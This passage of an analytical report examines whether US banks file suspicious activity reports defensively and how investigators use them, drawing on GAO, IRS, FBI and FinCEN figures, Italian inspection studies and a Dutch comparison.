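Filings were flat in 2024 and rose by 8 percent in calendar 2025, the first full year after the TD Bank order, according to Forvis Mazars. FinCEN's fiscal-year count, which includes follow-up reports, rose by only about 2 percent. Both figures are far below the growth in 2005. The slower growth doesn't prove that banks have stopped caring about penalties, because a bank that already files whenever it is in doubt has little room to file more, and the industry had already been through twenty years of enforcement by the time of the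 TD Bank order.

Simons reports Richards as saying that regulators have sanctioned institutions over their SAR filings only for failing to file or filing late, and that he had never heard of a sanction for filing too many.

### Fines, reports and prosecutions

Takáts used US data to check his theory that excessive fines produce more reports and fewer prosecutions. He reports that FinCEN's fines for neglecting SAR duties rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $24.5 million in 2003 and $35 million in 2004. Bank reports more than quadrupled between 1997 and 2004. The number of federal cases in which money laundering was the most serious offense peaked in 1999 and then declined, both for cases prosecutors opened and for cases courts closed. He also cites estimates that laundering stayed roughly constant at about 8 percent of GDP, so a drop in laundering would not explain the decline in cases.

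The timing fits the theory less well than this summary suggests. Prosecutions began to fall three years before FinCEN levied its first SAR fines, and the prosecution data end in 2003, before the Riggs, AmSouth and Arab Bank penalties. Takáts does have a longer series, from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, in which fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, but it includes individuals, many of whom were presumably launderers and not negligent bankers. Banks filed only about 120,000 reports in 1999, when prosecutions peaked, so dilution can explain the decline only if investigators already had too many reports at around that number.

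Prosecutions are also an imperfect measure of how useful the reports were. A drug trafficker whom a SAR helped to convict might not appear in the series if laundering was not the most serious offense. Prosecutors can also change which charges they favor, and agencies may have moved staff away from ordinary laundering cases after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The decline is compatible with Takáts's theory, but also with these other explanations.

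He also cites the faster growth of bank filings after 2001 as support. He calculates that annual filings rose by an average of 20,381 a year from 1997 to 2000 and 44,531 a year from 2001 to 2004, but he appears to have divided three years of growth by four. The correct averages are about 27,000 and 59,000, which have the same ratio. In percentage terms, growth slowed slightly, from 26 percent a year to 23 percent.

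*Acceleration in Suspicious Activity Reporting Warrants Another Look*, an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, has a similar difficulty. It extended the trend in bank filings from before the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 in a straight line to 2014. The line reached about 600,000 reports, but banks filed 927,000, or 55 percent more. The Act had not widened the range of activity that banks had to report, so the think tank inferred that something else had changed. It suggested banks' concern for their reputation, stricter regulators, natural growth in reportable transactions and a tendency to report when in doubt, but acknowledged that it could not tell from the data which of these explained the increase.

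Bank filings appear to accelerate after 2001 when compared with a straight-line projection of the earlier trend, but to slow down when compared with constant percentage growth. They grew by about 26 percent a year between 1997 and 2001. Had they grown by 25 percent a year from 2001 onward, they would have reached 3.7 million in 2014, four times the actual number, although it would be unreasonable to expect a new reporting system to keep growing that fast.

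### Automated monitoring

The people GAO interviewed for its 2009 study attributed the growth in filings to automated monitoring, enforcement actions, greater awareness after the September 11 attacks, better training and the common examination manual that regulators issued in 2005. GAO concluded that nobody could determine how much each factor contributed.

Software is a plausible cause because it can easily detect structuring. FinCEN officials told GAO that most institutions had systems able to do this. The category that combines structuring with money laundering and other BSA violations made up almost 48 percent of the activity that depository institutions reported between 1996 and 2007.

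Filings grew at different times at different institutions. Reports from the largest banks and thrifts increased most between 2004 and 2005, while those from the smallest credit unions (under $10 million in assets) nearly doubled a year later. Credit unions that small seem unlikely to have bought elaborate monitoring systems, so training, the new manual or anxiety about examiners may better explain their increase. They filed only 0.2 percent of depository institutions' reports in 2007, so they barely affect the total.

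Automation and fear of penalties are also hard to separate as causes of increased filing. A bank may buy monitoring software and set its alert thresholds low because it fears a penalty like AmSouth's. The software then produces more alerts, and some of them become SARs. An interviewee could truthfully attribute the increase to automation even though the threat of a penalty prompted the purchase.

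### More fraud, or more attention to it

Some kinds of report have grown much faster than the total. In the first half of 2008, as the housing market was collapsing, reports of mortgage fraud rose by about 40 percent and reports of wire transfer fraud by 87 percent from a year earlier, according to FinCEN. Total bank filings grew by 13 percent that year.

Check fraud is the clearest recent example. Banks filed 1,827,917 SARs in 2022, over 400,000 more than in 2021, according to Reg Report's *2023 suspicious activity reports on pace to exceed 2022 levels* (2023). Reports of check fraud rose from about 350,000 to 683,000 over the same two years, which Simons attributes mainly to criminal rings that steal checks from the mail and alter them. One report can list several kinds of activity, so check fraud may not have caused the whole difference of 333,000, but it could still account for most of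 the growth in bank filings that year. Banks often lose money to check fraud, so they have a reason to report it that has little to do with examiners.

Reports can also fall when the underlying activity does. Reports of suspected human smuggling dropped 62 percent, from 29,266 in 2024 to 11,018 in 2025, as illegal crossings of the southwest border declined sharply, according to a FinCEN analysis summarized by Orrick (2026). Money services businesses filed about 97 percent of the smuggling reports from 2023 to 2025. The decline in crossings is a more likely cause of the drop than a change in how much these businesses feared penalties.

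Reports of a crime can increase even when the crime itself does not. Mortgage fraud reports fell from 92,561 in 2011 to 69,277 in 2012, and FinCEN suggested this was because the 2011 figure had been unusually high, according to JD Supra. Investors had been demanding that banks buy back bad mortgages, which led the banks to review how they had made the loans. The resulting reports may have described real fraud, but much of it would have been old.

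### Repeat reports and AI drafting

A bank that keeps an account open while suspicious activity continues may file several reports a year on the same customer. The number of SARs is therefore larger than the number of suspects, and some SARs repeat information that FinCEN already has. These repeats can explain growth in the total only if their share increases. The fiscal-year count, which includes repeats, was about 21 percent higher than the count of original reports in 2023, 24 percent higher in 2024 and 17 percent higher in 2025. The two series cover slightly different months, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign of a steady rise. Original reports also grew by 8 percent in 2025.

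Software that writes the narrative could have a different effect from software that raises alerts. It reduces the work of filing after an analyst has reviewed the case, and in Takáts's model lower reporting costs make a bank more willing to file on weak suspicion. Banks can now use language models for this task. The published totals do not separate machine-drafted reports from others, so the increase in 2025 is not evidence of such an effect. These tools do not explain the jump in bank filings in 2022, because capable language models became widely available only at the end of that year. Total filings have grown more slowly since then, by a little under 4 percent a year in FinCEN's fiscal-year figures. If AI drafting has increased filings, its effect has so far been too small to distinguish from those of other causes.

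### Inferring motive from the record

The enforcement cases show that banks have good reason to fear filing too little, but they are much weaker evidence of how many reports this fear adds. The cases against Riggs, AmSouth and Arab Bank all concerned missing reports, and a bank that files too many trivial ones would not appear in an enforcement order. The cases also show that banks can underreport in a system that critics accuse of overreporting. A bank may report thousands of harmless cash deposits and still overlook a major launderer.

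The yearly totals include every report, whatever the reason for it, so they don't separate the possible causes. The years just after 2003 are especially hard to interpret because penalties, the use of monitoring software, examination standards and some kinds of fraud all rose together. A better test would compare banks under strong pressure from regulators with similar banks under less pressure in the same year, when both faced the same wave of fraud and could buy the same software.

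## How American investigators use the reports

Filing records don't show why a bank filed a report, but one can still ask whether anyone used it. The answer depends on whether "use" includes only reports that start a case (lead use) or also reports that investigators find when they look up an existing suspect (search use). It also depends on when one counts, because some reports become useful only years later.

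Agencies and banks also quote different percentages. Agencies usually publish the share of their cases that involve a report, which is high, while banks usually quote the share of their reports that lead to a response from investigators, which is low. Both can be right because there are far more reports than cases. Suppose an agency has 2,500 cases and finds four useful reports for each. Reports have then helped with every case, but the agency has used only 10,000 of them, or 0.2 percent of the 4.8 million SARs that FinCEN received in fiscal 2025.

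### GAO's survey of federal staff

For its 2020 study, GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors about their work from 2015 through 2018. It designed the sample to represent such staff at six federal bodies: the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, Homeland Security Investigations, the Secret Service, the U.S. Attorneys' Offices and IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the tax authority's financial crime branch. About 57 percent of those surveyed replied.

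GAO estimated that 72 percent of those who conducted investigations used BSA reports, a term that covers SARs, CTRs and a few rarer forms. The figure was 59 percent for starting investigations and 44 percent for prosecutions, with a margin of error of about three points. GAO then asked the people who used the reports how often they found relevant ones.

| Purpose | Share of users who found relevant reports at least occasionally |
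|---|---|
| Identifying possible subjects for a new investigation | 93% |
| Learning more about a known subject | 92% |
| Confirming information about a subject | 93% |
| Finding assets for forfeiture or restitution | 78% |
| Dropping or narrowing an investigation | 61% |
| Bringing additional charges in a prosecution | 83% |
| Adding defendants to a prosecution | 78% |

"At least occasionally" combines people who almost always found something with people who found something only now and then, so the table makes the benefit look more routine than it is. Someone who used one report in four years also counts as a user. But the figure for prosecutions may be too low, because SARs are confidential. An investigator may give a prosecutor a suspect's account records without the SAR that led to them, and the prosecutor may never know it existed. FBI agents can likewise receive results from a central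 team without knowing where they came from.

Staff used BSA reports more for some types of crime than others. Among those who worked on fraud, 89 percent used the reports for it, compared with 86 percent for money laundering and 74 percent for drug trafficking. The shares were much lower for human trafficking (27 percent), human smuggling (25 percent) and weapons proliferation (14 percent). Poor labeling may explain part of the gap, because the SAR form had no separate categories for human trafficking and human smuggling until 2018.

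At least 74 percent of users said they could not get the same information elsewhere, or could get it only less efficiently. Without a SAR, an investigator may first need informants or surveillance to find out where a suspect banks. A prosecutor then has to obtain a subpoena, and the bank's records may reveal accounts at other banks, which require more subpoenas. One agency told GAO that this process can take weeks or months. A SAR identifies the bank immediately, and the bank must provide the supporting documents on request, without a subpoena. This is true even if the bank's suspicion was weak or concerned a different offense, so a defensively filed report can still save an investigator time.

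The same study cites a December 2019 FinCEN statement that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60 percent of all SARs. FinCEN's system records whether a user has viewed or downloaded a report, which is very different from using it in a case. The system also misses some readers, because ten federal agencies downloaded the whole database to their own computers. FBI officials said they search every report electronically. The 60 percent figure may no longer hold, because filings have grown considerably since 2019, when institutions filed about 2.3 million SARs.

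### Figures from the IRS, the FBI and FinCEN

IRS-CI publishes the clearest figures for separating lead use from search use. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, 79.7 percent of the investigations IRS-CI opened in fiscal 2025 had a SAR associated with the main suspect. Only 11.7 percent began with a BSA report of any kind, and 89.3 percent of those began with a SAR, so about 10 percent of all the investigations began with a SAR. Investigations in which the main suspect had a SAR but the case began some other way were six or seven times as common.

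The published percentages imply that IRS-CI opened about 2,560 investigations that year and that about 270 of them began with a SAR, or one such investigation for every 18,000 SARs filed. Other agencies also open cases from SARs, so the overall rate is higher, but IRS-CI investigators use the database mostly to look up people they already suspect.

A SAR "associated with" a suspect may not have helped the investigation, because the bank may have filed it only after a subpoena alerted it to the case. A CTR is even weaker evidence that the reports help, because institutions file over 21 million of them a year and anyone who runs a cash business is likely to have some. The share of cases with a report also varies by crime. From 2023 to 2025, 99 percent of the agency's cases on refund fraud and other false claims had a BSA report on the main suspect, compared with 63 percent of its employment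 tax cases.

The IRS (2026) also gives a 98 percent conviction rate for cases that used BSA reports, but no rate for cases that did not. Its figures show that 88.6 percent of investigations opened in 2025 had a report on the main suspect, the same share as among cases the agency recommended for prosecution from 2023 to 2025. If having a report made a case more likely to be recommended, we would expect the share to be higher among recommended cases. The equal shares hint that it does not, but only weakly, because the periods differ.

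The FBI counts the SARs that name people under investigation in five of its programs. The figures for fiscal 2024 come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), and those for 2025 from FinCEN's review the following year.

| FBI program | SARs on subjects, 2024 | SARs on subjects, 2025 | Investigations linked to a SAR or CTR, 2024 | Investigations linked to a SAR or CTR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
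| Complex financial crime | 11,660 | 14,167 | 32% | 38.8% |
| International terrorism | 772 | 636 | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| Organized crime drug enforcement | 4,690 | 2,173 | 40% | 47.6% |
| Public corruption | 2,031 | 1,990 | 24.7% | 27.4% |
| Transnational organized crime | 3,652 | 1,166 | 20.8% | 32.8% |

The 2025 counts add up to about 20,000 SARs, or 0.4 percent of the year's filings. Yet almost half of the drug investigations and more than a third of the complex financial ones were linked to a SAR or CTR. The linked share of drug investigations rose in 2025 even though the number of SARs on their subjects fell by more than half. Either the FBI had fewer such investigations open or it changed how it counted, so the higher share does not show that the reports became more useful.

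FinCEN also reports more than 63.9 million database searches in fiscal 2025. Users at 464 agencies made about 2.5 million of these with FinCEN's own search tool. The other 61.4 million took place on federal agencies' internal systems. IRS-CI alone ran 3.9 million searches, or about 1,500 for each case it opened, which suggests that many were automated or exploratory. The total includes searches that returned nothing as well as those that solved a case.

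Other official figures are even less informative about the reports' contribution. FinCEN states that financial analysis of BSA reports benefited the "vast majority" of more than 27,000 new investigations by Homeland Security Investigations in 2024, but does not say how many or how. In FinCEN's 2025 survey of database users, 90 percent of about 1,400 respondents said the data helped identify new leads, and 86 percent said they used it to open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make these results less useful. A similar number responded in 2024, when more than 12,000 people had access, so about one in eight took part. People who find the database helpful seem more likely to fill in a survey about it.

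### Missing statistics on outcomes

To get better figures, Congress used a 2021 defense law to require the Justice Department to give the Treasury annual statistics on the use of BSA reports, including how often they contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO reviewed the department's first report in 2022 and found that none of the agencies the department had contacted had supplied those statistics. The report instead contained qualitative information and numbers that FinCEN already had.

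The department could have avoided some of the gap. Two agencies tracked certain uses of the reports, but the department left out their data because it had no procedure for following up on its requests. It also designed its own report without involving its chief information officer or statistics bureau. GAO recommended that it involve both and include BSA data in its plan to improve record-keeping across the department.

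Officials at the Executive Office for U.S. Attorneys told GAO for its 2020 study that their case system did not record whether a BSA report had helped to start or support a case. Even with such a record, someone would have to decide how much credit to give a SAR in a case that also involved informants, wiretaps and bank records. In 2024, GAO was still calling for a consistent method to track the outcomes of federal work against illicit finance.

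Without this information, FinCEN can't tell a bank which of its reports were useful. A bank that wanted to file fewer weak reports would have to guess which ones investigators don't need.

### The banks' figure of 4 percent

Critics of the system often say that law enforcement follows up on only 4 percent of SARs. The number comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. The survey covered 19 of its members, with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs and 5.2 million CTRs.

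The institute's claim is narrower than the version usually quoted. Among banks that record inquiries from law enforcement, "a median of 4% of SARs" warranted follow-up inquiries. The summary does not specify how many of the nineteen banks keep such records or exactly what counts as a follow-up inquiry, but the figure can include only contacts that reached a bank and that the bank connected with a SAR.

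A median is the figure for the middle bank, which may differ greatly from the share of all SARs that investigators ask about. Suppose three banks file 1,000, 10,000 and 500,000 reports, and investigators ask about 1 percent, 4 percent and 10 percent of them, respectively. The median is 4 percent, but investigators ask about almost 10 percent of all the reports. Swapping the rates of the smallest and largest banks leaves the median at 4 percent but lowers the overall share to about 1 percent.

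Later accounts left out these qualifications. American Banker's *Is there a better way to fight money laundering* reported that agencies followed up on only 4 percent of the SARs. The Bank Policy Institute itself later wrote that only about 4 percent of the 640,000 "resulted in any follow-up from law enforcement." The survey can't support that claim, because an agent can read a SAR, learn something from it and close the file without contacting the bank. The survey also took place in 2018 and covered reports from 2017, so it missed any that became useful later.

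There may also be errors in the other direction. An agent who asks about a customer may not have known of the SAR, or may have had no interest in it. Inquiries are also only a first step, and many presumably produce no useful results.

Even so, the survey is useful evidence of how often SARs serve as leads. An investigator who opens a case because of a SAR will usually want the supporting documents, which the bank holds. A low rate of inquiries suggests that few SARs start a serious investigation soon after filing, which fits the IRS-CI figures. It is much weaker evidence of how much investigators use SARs in searches. The institute has an interest in lighter duties for its members, just as FinCEN and the agencies have an interest in showing that the data they receive is valuable.

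### The 5.4 percent figure is about cash reports

According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), financial institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed only about 5.4 percent of them, or about 9 million, through FinCEN's portal during that period. GAO concluded that most CTRs go unused and recommended that FinCEN find ways to reduce their number.

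The figure covers CTRs, not SARs, and it does not measure defensive filing because banks have no choice about filing CTRs. The nearest equivalent for SARs is FinCEN's claim that law enforcement had reviewed at least 60 percent of them.

GAO also reports that in 2023, agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the CTRs filed over the previous ten years, counting access through their internal systems. This is lower than the 5.4 percent figure because it covers one year of access instead of ten. Nobody has published a ten-year figure that includes internal systems, but it would presumably be higher than both.

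Agencies accessed only a small fraction of CTRs, but 66.8 percent of the investigations that IRS-CI opened in fiscal 2025 had a CTR on the main suspect. In 46 percent of the investigations, the main suspect had a CTR for less than $20,000. An official might abolish most CTRs based on the share accessed, but keep them all based on the case figures.

### Complaints from investigators

Bankers complain about the number of reports much more than American investigators do. The harshest assessment from people who receive the reports comes from abroad. Past and present heads of financial intelligence units said in a British study that 80 to 90 percent of reports had no operational value to active investigations, according to the National Law Review. American officials more often complain about particular kinds of report. Some agencies told GAO that CTRs combining the transactions of many unrelated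 people gave them no useful information.

Officials at two federal agencies said that investigators who search SAR narratives for words related to a topic can miss relevant reports, because banks use different terms for the same activity. If banks file more SARs with vague or formulaic narratives, these searches will return more irrelevant reports without necessarily finding the important ones.

Many police departments, by contrast, see no reports at all. In 2018, less than 1 percent of local agencies had direct access to the database. The others could ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search it for them, but GAO estimated that only 4 to 8 percent of state and local police departments did so. State coordinators told GAO that a request needs a case number, so departments without direct access can't use the database to find new leads. One coordinator said that agencies might limit their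 requests to significant cases to avoid overburdening the coordinator. Some reports may therefore go unused because the officers who need them can't easily search for them, and reducing the number of filings would not make searching easier for those officers.

When GAO asked law enforcement agencies about proposals that would reduce filing, they generally objected that they would lose intelligence. Their objections are evidence that investigators value the archive, but an agency that receives reports for free will want to keep any report that has even a small chance of being useful, whatever it costs the bank.

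### What a report costs a bank

GAO estimated the compliance costs of 11 banks in 2018, leaving out overheads such as office space. The costs ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at one of the two largest banks. They were about 2 percent of operating expenses for the three smallest banks and 0.6 percent for the three largest. GAO chose the banks for variety, so their averages don't represent the industry.

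The cost per SAR varied even more, from $309 to $17,773. The bank with the lowest cost mostly reported structuring, which took less than two hours per case. The bank with the highest cost filed only two SARs, both about possible fraud involving older customers, and spent about 80 hours on each. The two largest banks spent $499 and $1,325 per SAR. These figures exclude software costs.

Monitoring accounts and investigating alerts made up about 83 percent of these costs, while completing and filing the SARs made up about 7 percent. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 of them and filed nine SARs. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed one SAR for every 25 alerts. Banks therefore report far less than in the extreme case of Takáts's model, in which they report everything, although fear of penalties may also inflate the number of alerts.

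A bank that decides not to file a SAR after an analyst has investigated the case saves about 7 percent of the SAR's cost, which is roughly $35 at one of the two largest banks and $93 at the other. It would save most of the cost only by not looking at the activity at all.

### The case that most reports are wasted

Banks argue that their compliance staff could be doing more useful work. The institute's nineteen members employed over 14,000 people on BSA compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it. The Clearing House (2017), another group that represents large banks, argued that many if not most of the resources the industry spends on this work have limited benefit for law enforcement or national security. In his 2018 testimony to a Senate committee (*Testimony of Greg Baer*), Baer said officials would rather see banks put significant resources into in-house teams that find new ways to detect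 serious crime. He compared the present system to a police force whose officers risk being fired mainly for failing to write a ticket or make an arrest.

On this view, low follow-up is a sign that banks spend their effort on the wrong cases. Money Laundering News' *U.K. Think Tank Report Criticizes International AML Reporting Regimes* quotes The Clearing House as also complaining of "massive amounts of noise" in the SAR database and that law enforcement had no way to say whether a report produced a lead. An analyst who writes up a series of small cash deposits has less time for a complicated network of shell companies. And since nobody tells the bank that the deposits produced no lead, it will write up the next set in the same way.

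FinCEN's figures give this argument some support. In fiscal 2024 it published seven notices asking institutions to watch for particular threats and to mark the resulting SARs with a key term. Only about 2,200 of the 4.7 million SARs filed that year were marked this way, including 30 on Iran-backed terrorist organizations and 70 on fentanyl and other synthetic opioids. Banks may have reported the same threats without using the key term, and some of the notices came out late in the year.

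### The case for a large archive

Defenders of the reporting system can accept nearly all of these numbers and still argue that the reports are useful. Banks can't know which customers will become suspects in five years, and a report costs little to store. If most of the benefit comes from later searches of stored reports, we should expect investigators to follow up on few reports immediately.

Investigators can also use the archive to find connections that no single bank could see. Each year FinCEN gives awards to investigators who made good use of BSA reports. In fiscal 2025, agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions, in which investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions. They reviewed an average of 437 reports per case, many of which probably looked trivial to the banks that filed them. Agencies chose these cases because the reports mattered, so they show the archive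 at its most useful.

Connections between reports can even make an archive's value grow faster than its size. Suppose a payment between two criminals attracts attention only if both their banks have filed reports on them, and each bank independently has a 10 percent chance of having filed. Both reports will exist in 1 percent of cases. If banks double their reporting and the chance rises to 20 percent, both will exist in 4 percent of cases.

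This works only if the additional reports cover new people who are as likely to be criminals as those the banks already report. But banks report the most suspicious customers first, so each new customer they report is more likely to be innocent than the last. Another report on somebody already in the database adds little. There is also less room for improvement than there used to be. About 80 percent of IRS-CI's new cases already have a SAR on the main suspect, so more filing could supply a first SAR on that person in at most one case in five.

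### The value of one more report

To choose between these positions, we would need to know the value of the marginal report, one that a bank would drop if it raised its standard slightly. For example, we could ask how many investigations would have failed, taken longer or never begun if banks and other filers had left out the weakest tenth of their SARs in fiscal 2025, about 480,000 reports.

The published percentages describe reports in general, so they don't show how many useful reports cutting the weakest tenth would lose. Suppose that investigators use 4 percent of all SARs. That average is consistent with their using 4 percent of the weakest tenth, in which case cutting it would lose about 19,000 useful reports, or with their using almost none of it, in which case cutting it would lose almost none.

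The costs are easier to estimate, though only roughly. Leaving out 480,000 reports, at $35 to $93 each, would save filers about $17 million to $45 million. If filers could also avoid monitoring and investigating those customers, they would save about $240 million to $640 million. Both estimates are based on the two largest banks in GAO's sample, which may not be typical of all filers. They also exclude the time officials spend reading weak reports and the loss of privacy for the innocent people named in them. If the bank would have investigated the customer anyway, a weak report is therefore worth filing when its expected benefit exceeds perhaps $100 plus the value of the officials' time and the lost privacy.

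FinCEN could use records that it and other agencies already keep to estimate the benefit. It could ask filers to rate the strength of each suspicion, hide the ratings from investigators, and check after five years how often anyone had opened the weakest reports. It could then ask a sample of the investigators who opened them whether the report had changed what they did and whether they could have found the information elsewhere. GAO's survey asked about alternatives, but only for useful reports as a whole. The study would not need thousands of institutions to take part, because ten institutions filed about 45 percent of all SARs in fiscal 2024.

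## Statistical studies of bank inspections and comparisons between countries

Unlike American filing totals, Italian records allow a comparison of banks under different pressure in the same year. Gara and colleagues compared banks that supervisors inspected with banks that they did not inspect over the same period. Italian banks send suspicious transaction reports, the equivalent of SARs, to the Unità di Informazione Finanziaria (UIF), Italy's counterpart to FinCEN. The UIF grades every report for risk, so the researchers could also check whether inspections changed the quality of the reports.

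### What happens after an inspection

The quarterly data cover 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. The average bank filed 20 reports a quarter, but the median was only two and the maximum was 3,900. Supervisors inspected 325 of the banks. They took disciplinary action after 192 inspections, in 77 cases because of failings in reporting.

Inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before the inspection and 40 after it. This near doubling exaggerates the effect of inspection, because the two averages cover different mixes of banks, and those in the second were larger. They handled about €10.1 billion of transactions a quarter, compared with €6.8 billion for those in the first.

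The researchers therefore used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in an inspected bank's reports from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after it and subtracts the change at uninspected banks over the same period. If inspected banks go from 22 reports to 27 while uninspected banks go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of the inspection is 5 − 2 = 3 reports. Both groups faced the same economy and the same criminals, so the increase of two at uninspected banks estimates how much reports at inspected banks would have risen without an inspection.

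This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without inspections. Nobody can check that directly, but the two groups followed similar trends in the quarters before inspection. Gara and colleagues' preferred version also gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in type, region, size, past reporting and compliance in 2011. Only 25 of the inspections were mainly about reporting, which makes it less likely that supervisors picked most banks because their reports had just dropped. If they had, an ordinary recovery would have looked like an effect of the inspection.

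| Type of report | Additional reports per bank per quarter | Increase relative to the average bank |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 3.6 | 18% |
| Rated high-risk by the UIF | 1.7 | 17% |
| Rated low-risk by the UIF | 1.6 | 16% |
| Rated high-risk by the bank | 2.2 | 17% |
| Rated low-risk by the bank | 0.5 | 7% |

The rows don't add up exactly because the samples differ slightly. Both the UIF and the banks use a scale that runs up to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as high-risk. Two simpler versions of the analysis gave somewhat larger increases in total reports, of 4.0 and 4.7 per quarter.

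These figures come close to measuring marginal reports, the ones that banks would not have filed under less pressure. The UIF rated about half of all Italian bank reports as high-risk, and about half of the additional ones. If banks had responded to inspections by filing their weakest cases, the high-risk share would have been much lower among the additional reports. The study estimates that the high-risk share rose by about 3 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 9, so a small decline is possible.

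After an inspection, the share of reports that a bank itself rated as high-risk rose by about 7 percentage points, while the UIF's ratings showed no clear change. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks may have made a real effort and believed they were finding riskier cases, or that they may have only wanted to give that impression. The second explanation would be a mild form of defensive behavior, in which a bank exaggerates its suspicion to satisfy a supervisor. Even before inspections, banks tended to rate their reports as riskier than the UIF did.

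Almost all of the increase came from banks that supervisors disciplined. An inspection without consequences added about 1.2 reports a quarter, too few to distinguish from chance, while disciplinary action added another 4.1. The increase was also greater at large banks, nearly eight reports a quarter compared with two at small ones, although large banks file more to begin with.

This is good evidence against the simple version of the crying-wolf theory, in which any additional pressure produces worthless reports. It is consistent with Takáts's model, in which additional pressure does harm only when the fine is already high. Banks that supervisors had just disciplined were probably still reporting too little.

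The UIF's rating is also an early judgment by software and analysts, so it doesn't show what investigators later did with the report. All four researchers worked at the Bank of Italy, two of them in the UIF, and these two authorities carry out the inspections. The researchers were therefore evaluating their own employer, though with better data than any outsider could get.

### Did Italian bankers start to cry wolf?

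Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues studied a 2009 reform that affected all Italian banks at once, and reached a less favorable conclusion. The reform replaced standard criteria for what banks must report with a risk-based approach, under which banks rely more on their own judgment of each customer. It was supposed to reduce needless reports without causing banks to miss more launderers.

Their data consist of 412 observations, one for each Italian province in each year from 2009 to 2012. They wanted to know how much evidence bankers required before filing a report, which nobody can observe. As a substitute, they divided the number of reports in each province by the number of crimes that tend to produce dirty money, such as drug trafficking, fraud and usury, and combined the results into a single index. More reports per crime would mean that bankers required less evidence.

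By this measure, the standard of evidence fell every year. Relative to the volume of banking, reports rose while the number of laundering cases known to the police stayed roughly level. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues infer that bankers lowered their standard, named more innocent customers and missed fewer launderers. The UIF's records of what it did with the reports give some direct support to the inference that bankers named more innocent customers, but the other two inferences have none.

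| Year | Received but not analyzed | Dismissed, as a share of reports analyzed | Dismissed, as a share of reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.7% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| 2009 | 12.4% | 20.7% | 18.1% |
| 2010 | 27.9% | 13.1% | 9.4% |
| 2011 | 37.4% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 2012 | 7.5% | 5.4% | 5.0% |

Dismissals jumped in 2009, as we would expect if banks began to file out of caution. They then fell below their pre-reform level, even though banks were filing more than ever. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues attribute the improvement to a new computer system at the UIF. That is plausible, but if so, the dismissal rate depends on how the agency works as well as on how good the reports are. The first column measures the backlog of reports that nobody has analyzed, which may include excellent ones.

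The regressions have other weaknesses. The index of bankers' standards is built from the number of reports, so the finding that reports rise when standards fall is almost true by construction. Better software at the banks would also have raised the number of reports per crime, which would have looked like a lower standard.

The published text and results table are also inconsistent, so one of them must contain an error. According to the text, provinces where bankers required more evidence had less laundering, which in the model means that bankers were filing readily. The table shows the opposite sign. If the table is right, the model implies that bankers required slightly or much more evidence than is best for deterrence. The reform also applied to the whole country on the same date, so there were no unaffected banks for comparison.

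Both studies found that Italian banks report more under pressure from rules or supervisors. Their findings on report quality differ, but they measured different things. Gara and colleagues tested whether inspections made a bank's reports worse, so they could find steady quality even if Italian banks were already filing too much. The UIF gave about half of all reports a low rating both before and after inspection, so many of them could have been needless. Where the two studies do conflict, the inspection study deserves more weight because it has a comparison group and a rating for each report.

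### From Italian inspections to American fines

The Italian disciplinary actions ranged from letters of reprimand to financial penalties, and Gara and colleagues had too few cases to study each kind separately. Their estimate is therefore an average across all of them, and it doesn't show the effect of a penalty as large as those against Riggs or TD Bank.

Italian and American banks also start from different levels of reporting. The typical Italian bank filed only two reports a quarter, so it may well have been overlooking good cases that an inspector could make it look for. A large American bank that already files whenever it is in doubt has fewer such cases left to find, so more pressure could produce mostly weak reports, even though the same pressure worked well in Italy.

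American bankers told GAO that the AmSouth case had frightened the whole industry, including banks that had not been punished. Difference-in-differences can't detect this kind of effect, because it subtracts any change at uninspected banks. If an Italian bank filed more reports after hearing about a neighbor's inspection, the study would count the increase as part of the background trend and underestimate the total effect on filing. The results also would not reflect the quality of reports filed out of fear, although critics of the American system complain about those reports most.

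The results should apply better to routine American examinations, in which an examiner finds unreported activity at a bank and requires the bank to correct it. We would expect that bank's filings to rise moderately and their average quality to change little. Researchers studying very large fines have mostly had to compare countries that punish banks harshly with countries that don't.

### The Dutch exception and how it ended

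In *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, the best-known comparison of this kind, Unger and van Waarden (2009) observed that the United States and the Netherlands had both moved from fixed triggers toward the filer's judgment, with opposite results. American depository institutions nearly quadrupled their SARs between 2000 and 2007. Dutch reports, excluding those from money transfer firms, fell from 50,631 in 2005 (about 3,100 per million inhabitants) to 25,093 in 2007 (about 1,530 per million). The American figure for 2007 was about 2,150 per million.

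The Dutch reports also seemed to be better. Dutch firms report "unusual" transactions, and the national agency, FIU-the Netherlands, decides which are suspicious. In 2007 it declared 48 percent of the banks' reports suspicious. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007, while American ones declined.

Unger and van Waarden attributed the difference to the two countries' legal cultures. The maximum Dutch fine for failing to report was €150,000, and prosecutors settled three quarters of the cases they received for between €175 and €11,250. Dutch officials preferred to advise and educate businesses, and wrote the reporting criteria with trade associations. American banks faced penalties of $24 million to $80 million. Unger and van Waarden doubted that Congress could simply lower the fines, as Takáts recommended, because American law in general relies on lawsuits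 and severe punishment.

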